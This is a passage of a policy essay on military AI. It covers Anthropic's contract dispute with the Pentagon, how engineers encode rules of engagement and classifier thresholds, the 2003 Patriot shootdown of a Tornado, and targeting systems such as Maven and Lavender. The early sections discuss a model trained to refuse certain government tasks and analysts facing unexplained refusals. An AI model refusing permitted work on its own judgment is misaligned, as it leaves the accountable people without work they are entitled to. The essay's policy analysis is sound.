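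This clearly rules out a remote off switch and secret updates. It is less clear whether it rules out a refusal that the company trained into the model before delivery and disclosed to the buyer. A lawyer could argue that the government approved the refusal by buying the model. Another could reply that refusing a task still prevents the model's use for that task, and the Washington ruling would support that argument.

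The memorandum also requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to its policies. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) reads this as covering companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A single dispute over one clause presumably wouldn't qualify, but a company that puts the same usage policy in every contract might risk losing its contracts.

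### Who should set the limit

The Pentagon's argument is about who answers for the use of force. Voters can remove a government, and a court-martial can try a commander, but neither can do much about a supplier's chief executive. A military staff may also depend on software from several companies and can't plan an operation around each one's views on war. If a model refuses a task halfway through, there may be no time to replace it. Amodei accepted the general principle, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, "makes military decisions".

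Amodei told Michael that Anthropic based its proposed limits on its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. An engineer who has watched a model make thousands of mistakes may know something about it that a general doesn't. A company may also decline to sell something for a use it considers unsafe. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At the appeal hearing, Anthropic's lawyer said that a government dissatisfied with the model could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

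Anthropic's reliability argument works better for weapons than for surveillance. The company warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But it also said that existing law didn't account for what AI makes possible, and in a democracy, fixing that is normally the legislature's job. Reliability limits also go out of date, since a prohibition based on one model's performance may make no sense for its successor. The contract should therefore specify what test results would lift the prohibition.

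The Pentagon's argument is also incomplete, because it explains why officials should write the limits but doesn't ensure that any of them will. Neither argument settles the question before the courts, which is what the government may do to a company beyond switching to another supplier.

### Vague clauses

Neither side's preferred wording would have told an officer very much. Here is how "lethal autonomous warfare" might apply to some possible uses:

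| Use of the model | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| Ranking targets for an officer, who checks each one | Probably not |
| Ranking 200 targets for an officer, who has an hour to approve them all | Unclear, since 18 seconds each may not be much of a check |
| Flying a drone that picks its own targets but only jams them | Probably not, because jamming isn't lethal |
| Writing software for a drone that picks and kills its own targets | Apparently not, if weapons development is allowed |

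(The uses are invented, and the answers are a reading of the phrase, not rulings by Anthropic or the Pentagon.)

"Any lawful use" is no more precise. It probably permits autonomous weapons, since American policy does, but it leaves open who decides what the law allows in harder cases.

A clearer clause might read:

> The customer may not use the model to select and engage people unless a person has examined and approved each target. The customer's general counsel decides doubtful cases in writing before an operation. The company may not intervene during an operation.

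This clause would remove the need for the telephone call. Anthropic and the Pentagon would at least be arguing about the same thing, though Anthropic might object that the Pentagon would be judging its own compliance, and the Pentagon might object that the clause still forbids something lawful.

### Limits the operator can't see

Users may not know about a contract's limits, even when the clause is clear, because the contract is kept elsewhere and they reach the model through another company's software. An analyst who asks for a threat assessment and gets a refusal can't easily tell whether the cause is the law, the supplier's policy or a fault. Suppliers could give each unit a list of the tasks a model is likely to refuse, and testers could check the list before the unit relies on it.

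Changing supplier can remove a limit on military AI without anyone having to approve the change. In March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. If a targeting staff had got used to Claude refusing a certain kind of request, and so had never written the limit into its own procedures, the limit would disappear when a technician installed a different model.

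NSPM-11 also encourages agencies to adapt open-source AI and to develop their own, so some systems may not be subject to any supplier's usage policy. For those systems, any limits beyond the law have to come from the government, whose directive on autonomous weapons does not cover stand-alone targeting AI.

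## Turning written rules into software

A written rule has to be turned into software before a machine can apply it, and the last person to rewrite it is usually an engineer. An engineer who decides questions that the written rule left to a soldier's judgment is drafting part of the rule, even if they see the work as implementing someone else's decision and may never meet the commander who issued it.

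Horvitz, Young and colleagues wrote *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) for a commission that advised Congress on AI and national security. The paper describes a frequent gap between high-level goals for AI and what people do about them. It discusses the technical encoding of objectives and trade-offs under the heading of American values, and covers engineering practice in a separate chapter. Encoding belongs under values because many of the numbers in a weapon's software are decisions about whom to put at risk.

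### One sentence, taken apart

Suppose a navy has put an armed robot boat on guard at the oil terminal in place of the frigate. The commander's order contains this sentence:

> Between sunset and sunrise, the boat may fire on a motorboat that is within 1,000 metres of the terminal and shows hostile intent, unless the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

| Words in the order | What an engineer can write | What somebody still has to decide |
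|---|---|---|
| Between sunset and sunrise | A clock and a table of sunset times | Almost nothing |
| Within 1,000 metres of the terminal | A boundary on a chart | Whether to measure from the pier or from the tankers |
| A motorboat | A program that classifies radar or camera images | How confident the program must be |
| Shows hostile intent | Checks on speed, course and response to warnings | Which signs count, and at what values |
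| Excessive harm to civilians | At best, an estimate of how many people are nearby | How much harm is too much, and for what gain |

The time, the area and the class of target convert well to software. Sensors can measure or at least estimate them, and two people with the same readings would usually agree. Engineers still have some small choices to make, because a robot acts on a model of its surroundings built from its sensors, as Letendre (2020) explains in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A robot with only a heat camera would have only a map of temperatures. If the boat's radar can be wrong by 30 metres, an engineer has to decide whether a craft that appears to be 990 metres away is inside the boundary.

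Hostile intent is harder to encode because no sensor detects it. Letendre quotes two engineers who point out that people can only infer an intention, never observe it. She accepts their view that engineers could not yet automate this kind of reasoning, and concludes that a fully autonomous weapon was not technically feasible. That conclusion is outdated, because machine learning generalises from examples and today's AI models routinely guess at people's intentions.

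A team that trains a model to recognise hostile intent needs thousands of examples, each labelled hostile or harmless. The people who label them are defining "hostile intent". A lawyer can object to a sentence in a draft much more easily than to ten thousand labelled video clips.

Another reason proportionality is hard to turn into software is that civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. A program might estimate that four people are aboard a fishing boat near a tanker, but it can't calculate how many fishermen's deaths destroying the tanker would justify unless someone has given it a ratio, which few lawyers would want to approve.

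Here is how an engineer might deal with hostile intent anyway. The frigate's approved rules listed three signs that might together show it: high speed, a steady course towards a protected ship, and a failure to respond to warnings. The engineer turns them into this:

> Treat a craft as hostile if it is inside the boundary, is moving faster than 20 knots, is on a course that passes within 50 metres of a tanker, and has not slowed or turned within 20 seconds of a warning.

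| Craft | Result of the program | What an experienced officer might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Motorboat full of explosives, at 30 knots | Hostile | Hostile |
| Teenagers on jet skis who can't hear the loudspeaker, at 35 knots | Hostile | Teenagers |
| Harbour launch hurrying to an injured sailor on a tanker, at 25 knots | Hostile | Probably the launch the tanker asked for |
| Fishing boat full of explosives, at 8 knots | Not hostile | Odd, and worth a closer look |

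(The craft and the settings are invented.)

The program is a fair translation of the paragraph, but it is right about one craft in four. The engineer can try other numbers, such as a 40-second wait, which would give the teenagers longer to notice the warning. But a boat at 30 knots travels about 310 metres in the extra 20 seconds. Even if the warning began the moment the boat crossed the boundary, the boat would be about 380 metres from the terminal when the wait ended. If the navy has to stop it 200 metres out, it would have 12 seconds to do so.

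### Choosing a threshold

Some of these settings are confidence thresholds. A classifier gives each object a score, and the threshold is the score at which the software flags the object as hostile. Lowering the threshold makes the software flag more attackers, but also more innocent people.

Suppose an air-defence system follows 10,000 radar tracks in a week, of which 100 are hostile. The engineers can offer two settings. The loose one catches 95% of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The strict one catches 85% and wrongly flags 0.2%.

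| Setting | Hostile tracks caught | Hostile tracks missed | Others wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95 | 5 | 198 | 32% |
| Strict | 85 | 15 | About 20 | 81% |

Two out of three flags from the loose setting are wrong, because there are 99 other tracks for every hostile one. A commander who heard only that the setting catches 95% of attackers and misjudges 2% of everyone else would probably be pleased with it.

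Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one catches 10 more hostile tracks and wrongly flags about 178 more non-hostile ones, or roughly 18 for each extra hostile track caught. Hardly anyone would accept that if every flag led to a missile launch. It might be worthwhile if a flag only made an operator take a second look, provided the operator had time to check all 293 flags. The engineer who tunes the classifier may not know how the flags will be used. If a unit later starts firing on flags that it used to check, it changes the threshold's effect without changing the software.

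The price also depends on how rare attackers are. Here are the same two settings in quieter and busier weeks:

| Hostile tracks among 10,000 | Extra hostile tracks caught by the loose setting | Extra wrong flags | Wrong flags per extra hostile track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 162 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 178 | 18 |
| 10 | 1 | 180 | 180 |

The software is the same in every row. A threshold that makes sense under a mass attack may be indefensible a week later, when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. So somebody needs to review the threshold when the threat changes, as they would the written rules of engagement.

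Only the engineers can say which settings are available. A commander can't order a classifier to catch every attacker and never make a mistake. Choosing among the settings is a decision about the use of force, so it belongs to whoever is accountable for that force. The engineers could present each setting as the number of mistakes expected in a typical week. The commander would pick one, the legal adviser would check it against the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets, and the number would go into the order. These estimates come from tests, though, and will be wrong if the enemy or the weather behaves differently than in the tests.

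### The Tornado over Kuwait

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and the navigator. As the Tornado began its descent, the battery's radar display had shown it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

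The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, found that the Patriot crew had complied with their rules of engagement, which let them fire on anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. US Central Command agreed. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story, its officials attributed the misidentification to a failure in the aircraft's transponder, which should have identified the jet as friendly. The British board also concluded that the transponder had a fault, but it criticised the rules the crew had followed as well.

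The Patriot's software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also found that the rules of engagement weren't robust enough to stop a crew firing on a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.

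These two faults made each other worse. The rules of engagement let the crew fire on an anti-radiation missile, but the computer's criteria determined what counted as one. The problem would have been hard to see for an officer who read only the rules, which gave an ordinary right of self-defence, or for an engineer who read only the criteria, which carefully covered every known missile. Together they allowed a crew to shoot down a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder as it came in to land. The inquiry's summary doesn't identify who chose the criteria or whether any commander approved them.

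Broad criteria help protect the crew, because a missile that the system fails to recognise may kill them. The Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board, an independent panel that advises the US defense secretary, called this performance a "substantial success". The panel was also reviewing three friendly-fire incidents. Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, and the following week a Patriot missile hit a US Navy aircraft.

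The British board didn't blame the shootdown on the criteria and the rules of engagement alone. It listed eight contributory factors:

- the broad classification criteria
- the rules of engagement
- firing doctrine and training that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system
- the battery's isolation, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States
- missing codes for a second method of identifying friendly aircraft
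- the fault in the Tornado's transponder
- routes and airspace measures that took no account of where the Patriots were
- misleading instructions for aircrew about flying without a working transponder

A reply from the transponder would have prevented the engagement. If the crew had waited to fire, the aircraft's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it. Tighter criteria could also have saved the airmen, and the criteria may have been among the easiest things to check. The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem. Before the war, somebody could have compared those figures with the criteria and asked what would happen to an aircraft that failed to reply.

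### Arkin's ethical governor

Engineers have been trying to put rules of engagement into weapons software for about twenty years. In 2006 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed a project to do this to the US Army Research Office, which funded it for three years, according to Communications of the ACM. He and his students built a prototype "ethical governor", named after the device that stops a steam engine running too fast. The governor sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires, and it blocks any attack that breaks a rule.

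Each rule in the governor has a description in English, its source, a logical formula and a switch that makes it active or inactive. For example, the rule protecting cultural property blocks an attack if the robot has identified its target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The law of war goes in one store, designed so that changes need two people's permission, and the mission's rules of engagement go in another.

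The governor first checks the prohibitions and blocks the attack if any applies. Next it looks for a rule that requires an attack, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged", and holds fire if it finds none. Finally, it tries different weapons and release points to find the least harmful combination. A table sets the acceptable collateral damage for each level of target importance, from 1 to 5.

Arkin's team tried the governor on a simulated drone. In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, though the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

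These tests show that a program can apply written prohibitions if it already has a correct description of the scene. The tests didn't cover how to get that description. The researchers explicitly assumed that robots would eventually be able to identify targets accurately, and they used hypothetical weapon data and a hypothetical damage table. Communications of the ACM reported that it wasn't clear when, "if ever", the Department of Defense intended to use the system.

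The prototype still shows what engineers have to decide. Its damage table reduces proportionality to 20 boxes and permits high collateral damage for a target of the highest importance. Arkin's team filled the boxes with placeholders. For a real weapon, someone would have to choose the actual values, and there are no figures in the law to use.

Less obviously, the team also gave the governor rules that either forbid attacks or require them, whereas real rules of engagement mostly permit them. A pilot who may attack a convoy can decide that it isn't worth the lives of the people in the taxi, but the drone must attack once the damage is within the permitted level.

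*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion prototype, a "responsibility advisor" for use before a mission, and discusses the consequences of letting operators override the system. Overrides are a sensible precaution against a bad rule, but they also let an operator change the rules at the last moment. Even a lawyer who has reviewed every formula in the governor therefore needs to know who can switch them off.

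### Letendre's questions

Letendre, a law professor and dean at the US Air Force Academy, wants lawyers and engineers to understand each other during weapon design. Her 2020 article explains robotics to lawyers and gives them questions to ask. A companion article from 2016 explains the law of war to engineers and gives them questions to help clarify design specifications with lawyers.

One question for the engineers is how the system resolves conflicts between the behaviours it is supposed to follow. Letendre imagines a weapon with one instruction never to fire at a child and another that allows it to fire at anyone shooting at a friendly soldier. The two conflict when a gunman is holding a child hostage. The programmer may have given one instruction priority, either always or depending on the circumstances, or may have given each a "vote" on what the weapon does.

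A lawyer should ask which method the engineers chose, because the methods fail in different ways. If the instructions have a fixed priority, the lawyer can ask which one comes first. With voting, an engineer who later adds a third instruction may leave the child unprotected without changing the instruction that protects children.

Other questions cover what the system can perceive, how a person can check whether it has learned the proper lessons, and which decisions it leaves to the operator. There is also a request for a cheat sheet of the system's acronyms. Letendre suggests that commanders read the lists too. A commander who hears lawyers and engineers asking each other these questions can be more confident that they understand each other.

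She doesn't report any trial of the lists, so we don't know whether programmes that used them produced better rules. But they cost almost nothing and could reveal some obvious problems. A lawyer who asked what the Patriot's computer counted as an anti-radiation missile, and why, might have learned that its list covered the whole world. However, the lawyer also has to recognise a bad answer, and even a good conversation doesn't produce a text that anyone has to sign.

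### Rules of engagement as software clauses

The newest proposal, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026), sets out an "Autonomy Under Law Architecture", or AULA, for controlling AI agents through legal documents that people would sign and software could apply. Most of the paper concerns companies and civilian government, but one chapter covers defence.

A military planner would write the mission plan as a standard operation order, then add software clauses beside its paragraphs. Each clause states a condition, what it permits or forbids, and any notice the system must give. Rules of engagement and the commander's intent would also become clauses, and a legal officer would review them. In the general scheme, a drafting tool suggests clauses from a library, people accept or reject each one, and signing the document fixes the approved wording.

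A component called the "legal interlock" then checks each act before the system carries it out. It can allow the act, deny it, refer it to a named person or forward it to a control system elsewhere. In a drone or another physical system, a chip would enforce the decision even without a radio link. The clauses could require separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer for specified kinds of attack. The interlock also records the version of each clause it applied.

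The paper's best idea is a way to handle terms that don't convert into code. Blycha and colleagues accept that thresholds, boundaries and expiry dates suit code, and that standards such as reasonableness don't. They leave the standard in words and pair it with a clause that controls some related conduct without restating what the standard means. In their example, an AI agent must act "as a good agent" when buying cinema tickets. The paired clause requires it to call for instructions five times a day and buy nothing if nobody answers.

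For the robot boat, the drafter could leave "hostile intent" in words and pair it with this:

> The boat may not fire unless the officer of the watch has confirmed hostile intent for that craft within the last 15 seconds. If the link to the officer fails, the boat may not fire.

An engineer can code this exactly without anyone having to define hostile intent as a speed. But it depends on the link, which an attacker may try to jam. For the boat to defend the terminal without a link, the navy must again choose signs and numbers to define hostile intent.

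Pairing a written standard with a clause carries a further danger, because the clause governs what the system does at the time. Unless the drafter adds a second check against the standard itself, by a person or an AI model, the standard's wording matters mainly afterwards, in settling people's rights. That may be enough in a dispute over cinema tickets, but it doesn't help a fisherman who has already been shot. A legal officer therefore has to review the clause as if it were the whole rule.

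For weapons, all of this is still a proposal. The worked example in the defence chapter is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and Blycha and colleagues postpone lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They say the design may prevent particular failures, but they call these statements "design claims" that still need a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks. A simulation comparing harm with and without AULA is under way but has no results yet. Blycha and colleagues leave judgments of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer. They also warn that badly drafted clauses can do more harm than they prevent.

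The closest evidence they cite comes from two other researchers, Ben Kereopa-Yorke and Rodrigo Praino, who put a layer of fixed rules around AI models that give advice in the public sector. Across about 12,600 scored responses, the layer improved all four models tested. This supports keeping rules outside the model, where people can inspect them. But the models were answering single questions, and Kereopa-Yorke and Praino left AI agents out of their recommendations.

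### When AI writes the code

An engineer may now ask an AI model to turn a rule into software. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) says that AI tools, which once produced small pieces of code, can now generate nearly complete applications, write the tests and review the code.

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, sets the department's rules for using AI to write software. At a minimum, a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety. Teams must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and give it the same or similar review and testing as code that people write. They must also record which models and versions they used, along with any significant datasets. They may not put non-public code or documents into an AI service unless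 the service is approved and runs on the department's own systems, so an engineer couldn't paste secret rules of engagement into a public chatbot.

Developers remain fully accountable for code they generate with AI. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, took this to mean that personnel could be "on the hook" if things go badly. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, Pentagon guidance for software teams, explains the department's concern by citing research in which organisations that adopted AI coding quickly, without matching oversight, had more duplicated code and declining quality. In military software, such problems can endanger people.

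Code that determines when a robot boat fires is presumably critical to safety, so a person would have to approve it. But the instruction doesn't require that person to be a lawyer or an operator, or to have read the order. Reviewers must look for security vulnerabilities, safety implications, logical errors, subtle bugs and licensing problems. The list doesn't include checking whether the code matches the rule it is supposed to carry out. A program that treats 20 knots as high speed may have no bugs and still be wrong for a harbour where jet skis often go faster than that.

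If one model writes both the code and the tests, the tests may repeat the code's mistakes. Suppose the model writes code that counts a boat as obeying a warning only if it turns away. It may then write a test in which the boat turns, and the code will pass. The code would wrongly treat a skipper who cuts the engine and drifts as ignoring the warning, and a reviewer who looked only at the test results wouldn't know.

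The instruction also exempts software funded from research and prototype budgets until it moves into acquisition or operational use. The exemption is reasonable for experiments, but a threshold that an AI model suggested for a prototype can easily remain in the software after the exemption ends. By then it may look like an established setting.

### How conversion goes wrong

Some choices stay hidden because nobody realises they are choices. The robot boat's 20-second wait might come from the default setting of its loudspeaker software, which an engineer could have copied across without the commander ever hearing of it. Engineers can find these choices by listing every value that could change whether the weapon fires, along with who chose it and why. Any value with no recorded reason is worth discussing in a meeting.

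A program also applies its conditions literally. The boat's software clears a craft that has slowed after a warning, so it would clear an attacker who slowed from 30 knots to 29. The frigate's rules required a warning if time permitted, and an engineer might count the warning as given once the loudspeaker has played its message. The software would then count it even if the wind was too strong for the fishermen to hear it or they didn't speak the language, whereas a sailor on deck would notice that nobody had looked up.

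Turning a rule into code can remove exceptions that depend on a small word such as "may". Under the frigate's rules, three signs "may together show" hostile intent, so an officer who saw all three could still decide that these were teenagers. In the engineer's version, the three signs always establish hostile intent. Programmers can code an exception if somebody has written it down. Blycha and colleagues recall that researchers expressed the British Nationality Act as a logic program in 1986, using a method that can handle exceptions to general rules. Arkin's team likewise included a step for enemies who had surrendered or been wounded, although the robot would still have to recognise a surrender. The exceptions most likely to be lost are those that nobody wrote down because any sensible person would make them, such as the one for the launch on its way to an injured sailor.

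The legal adviser ought to catch these faults but may not be able to read the program. A signature on the original order doesn't help, because the faults arose after it was written. An engineer's explanation helps only if it is accurate, and the engineer will naturally explain what the code was meant to do rather than what it does.

Civilian governments have worked on this problem, mostly in pilot projects on rules for benefits and tax. Blycha and colleagues describe Catala, a programming language for legislation that sets each line of code beside the legal text it implements. The French public finance administration has used it to code parts of its tax law. Tax rules are easier to convert than rules about hostile intent because they are full of thresholds and dates. But the same layout would also suit the robot boat's rules, since a lawyer who has never written a program could compare the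 code with the approved paragraph, see that "may" had disappeared, and ask who chose the figure of 20 knots.

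## Setting limits for a mission or a target list

Engineers have to fix some of a weapon's settings years before anyone uses it, but others can wait until there is a mission. The commander should choose those, because the commander knows the current local conditions, such as where fishing boats are that week. For an autonomous weapon, these settings include its area, hours and permitted targets. If software draws up a target list, the commander also decides who may go on it, how many civilians a strike may endanger and how carefully someone must check each name.

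### Orders for a weapon that will lose contact

An underwater drone may be out of contact for weeks, and a missile-defence system may act too fast for anyone to follow. Because nobody can supervise either one as it operates, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt (2023) proposes in *Meaningful Human Command* that the commander think through the decisions beforehand and sign a document recording them, called an "advance control directive". The idea comes from medicine, where patients can write down which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide.

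The planning follows the ordinary steps of command, but in a simulation:

1. The staff collects information on its own forces, the enemy, and the likely weather and terrain.
2. It builds a digital copy of the area, with the weapon in it.
3. A team watches the weapon deal with many different situations. The team includes the commander, lawyers, engineers and people with operational experience. The simulation slows a fast weapon down and speeds a slow one up, so that people can follow each decision.
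4. The team compares ways of achieving the objective. It settles what the weapon may do and what must happen before it does it.
5. It writes these decisions as orders, sends them to the simulated weapon and checks that the weapon has interpreted them correctly.
6. It watches the results, adjusts the settings and tries again. When the commander is satisfied, the commander signs.

In the field, the weapon compares what its sensors detect with the situations in the directive and carries out the authorised actions. It keeps a record, which the commander receives when contact resumes.

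Devitt suggests nine items for the directive. Most are predictable, such as the weapon's weak points, the weather it can cope with, the authorised missions and the commander's attitude to risk. A less obvious and probably more useful item separates the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorised, so that an investigator can later tell whose decision went wrong.

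The directive also has to cover what the weapon will not do. Devitt imagines an autonomous vessel on a secret voyage that passes a stranded boat with Australian citizens aboard. Somebody has to decide in advance whether the vessel should reveal its presence to help them.

The commander who signs the directive needs detailed knowledge of the weapon. More senior commanders need a summary of its main decision points, and Devitt tentatively suggests that they should accept ultimate responsibility. The first directive for a weapon would take a lot of work, but a force could save time later by building a library and adapting old directives. Busy staff would then be tempted to paste in the last directive, as the NATO exercise planners did with their rules of engagement.

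The precedent from medicine is discouraging. Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives often make no difference to the outcomes that matter, because illness near the end of life changes quickly and patients can't discuss every possibility in enough depth. She argues that a machine is easier to plan for than a person, since its makers can limit what it does and it won't change its mind. But directives also fail in circumstances that nobody described in the document, and a weapon that can't depart from its orders may handle those worse than a doctor would. And unlike a patient who signs a directive about her own care, the people near a weapon's target haven't agreed to anything.

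### How large an area to sign for

Robert Work, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, had already proposed some rules for commanders in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a Washington think tank.) Shortened, the seven principles are:

1. A responsible human chain of command oversees every use of the weapon and sets its objectives, rules and limits.
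2. Only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill someone.
3. People cannot transfer responsibility for using force to a machine.
4. Whoever authorises or operates the weapon must know enough about its performance, the target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present.
5. Once a person has started the sequence, the weapon may complete it without further supervision, within its authorised limits.
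6. This is enough human judgment, as long as the attack follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack.
7. Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is misbehaving, and any unintended attack on noncombatants needs an investigation.

The permission to finish unsupervised is the controversial part. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants people to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon and switch it off in time. Work replies by citing a bomb that releases 40 small anti-armour weapons over a group of vehicles. The weapons strike within seconds, so supervising them would take 40 operators.

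That answer works well for a weapon that acts for a few seconds over vehicles a person has chosen, but less well for one that searches for hours, because the commander knows less and less about what it will encounter. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US military developed a small flying weapon called LOCAAS to find mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but CNAS recounts that the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially if the search grew larger or longer. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would have added cost and an enemy might have attacked it.

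A rough example shows why the area matters so much. Suppose every 100 square miles contains, on average, one harmless lorry that the software would mistake for a launcher.

| Search area the commander allows | Chance that it contains at least one such lorry |
|---|---|
| 10 square miles | 10% |
| 31 square miles | 27% |
| 62 square miles | 46% |
| 124 square miles | 71% |

(The number of lorries is invented. The calculation assumes that they are scattered at random and stay where they are. In a longer search, others would have time to drive in.)

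The weapon performs equally well in every row. The commander chooses how much risk to accept by drawing the boundary. That choice can be sensible only if somebody has measured how often the software makes this mistake.

### Can the commander foresee enough?

In *Autonomous weapons systems*, Corn (2016), a law professor and former Army lawyer, doubts that field commanders should carry the main responsibility. Corn points out that soldiers are autonomous too, but commanders can rely on soldiers because they train them, correct them and set an example. A truly autonomous weapon is more like a recruit straight from basic training, except that the recruit will start learning from the unit on the first day, while the commander has to trust the weapon's judgment without having shaped it.

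Courts can already hold commanders criminally responsible for war crimes when they should have known that their subordinates would commit them. Corn wants to apply the same test to the officials who buy and field autonomous weapons. An official who approved a weapon after an objectively inadequate review would be criminally responsible if the weapon then caused a violation of the law of war. To prevent such failures, Corn wants the military to define a weapon's task and purpose precisely before buying it. He would also require more confidence that the weapon will comply with the law than armies require of a new soldier. He admits that the law would have to change, since procurement officials seldom command anybody.

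This would give officials a strong reason to be careful. But Corn's examples suggest that field commanders matter more than he allows. Neither a landmine nor the Phalanx, a gun that defends warships against missiles, can tell a fighter from a civilian. Many countries have banned anti-personnel mines, but few people object to the Phalanx, because hardly anything else approaches a warship the way a missile does. The difference is where each weapon is used, and a commander decides where to use any weapon that can move.

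Devitt's conditions for moral responsibility are that the person decides freely, knows the circumstances, is capable of making the decision and can reasonably foresee its consequences. She adds that a commander who received only part of the relevant information can't be fully responsible. To see how this might work, take the drone that Pentagon officials have approved for attacking air-defence radars in open desert, and give it this directive:

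> The drone may attack air-defence radars of the two listed types inside the marked area between 02:00 and 05:00. It may not attack within 500 metres of a building. It must fly home at 05:00. This directive lapses if the newest pictures of the area are more than 24 hours old at launch.

| What goes wrong | Could the commander foresee it? | Who should mainly answer |
|---|---|---|
| The blast kills herders in tents that were visible in the pictures | Yes; a tent isn't a building, and the directive should have covered it | The commander |
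| The herders arrived after the last pictures | Yes, as a risk | The commander, for accepting pictures a day old |
| The software mistakes a weather radar for a listed type, and no test had included one | Probably not | The official who approved the tests |
| The software often makes that mistake, but nobody passed on the test report | No | Whoever kept the report back |

(The directive and the accidents are invented, and the last column is a moral judgment, not a statement of the law.)

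A commander can be responsible for harm to a herder without having foreseen that particular herder. Artillery officers don't know exactly where each shell will land, but they know how widely shells scatter, and we hold them responsible for firing near a village. A commander who issues a directive can be held responsible in the same way if the error rate is known, the mission is short and the surroundings are unlikely to change much. A three-hour mission over open desert probably meets these conditions, but a three-month patrol near a fishing port doesn't, because by the end the area no longer matches the description the commander signed.

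### What a commander sets for targeting AI

With targeting AI, a person still approves each attack, so the commander's rules apply to the people as well as the software. The main American program is the Maven Smart System. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes staff planning strikes in it by clicking, dragging and dropping, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports senior officials saying that Maven helped identify the most important targets in the war and choose weapons for them.

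A commander who uses such a system has four things to set:

| Setting | A question it has to answer | What happens if it is too loose |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a target | Does a policeman on the enemy's payroll count? | The list includes people the law protects |
| The civilian harm limit | How many expected civilian deaths need a more senior officer's approval? | Junior officers can approve strikes that kill whole families |
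| The checks required | What must a person confirm, and from how recent a source? | Mistakes in the data go straight through |
| The time allowed | How many targets must be ready, and by when? | Staff shorten the checks to meet the deadline |

A tight deadline can leave staff without enough time to do the required checks in full, even if nobody changes the rule. Suppose a commander wants 1,000 targets in 24 hours and requires a half-hour check on each. The checks add up to 500 hours of work, so finishing on time would take 21 teams working around the clock. A headquarters with five teams would have about seven minutes for each target.

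*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and 13,000 in the first month. Staffs had presumably prepared many of the first day's targets earlier, so the totals don't measure how long anyone spent on each. But former officials told Newsweek that the systems had largely worked as programmed and the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

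### Lavender

The most detailed account of these settings in use comes from Israel. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published Yuval Abraham's investigation *'Lavender'*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The Guardian also reported on their testimony.

They described a program that gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it flagged about 37,000 people. The total depended on the score the army set as its confidence threshold and on how it defined a Hamas operative. When the army used a broader definition, an officer said, the program began flagging police officers and civil defence workers.

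Early in the war, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. After that, the officers said, they could rely on the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One recalled spending about 20 seconds on a target. This check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. The officers also said that the army allowed a strike on a junior fighter to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians, and that it had several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander.

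The Israeli army denied much of this. It said it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist, and that Lavender is only a database for comparing intelligence sources. According to the army, analysts must examine each target independently, and officers must assess the expected civilian harm for each strike. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

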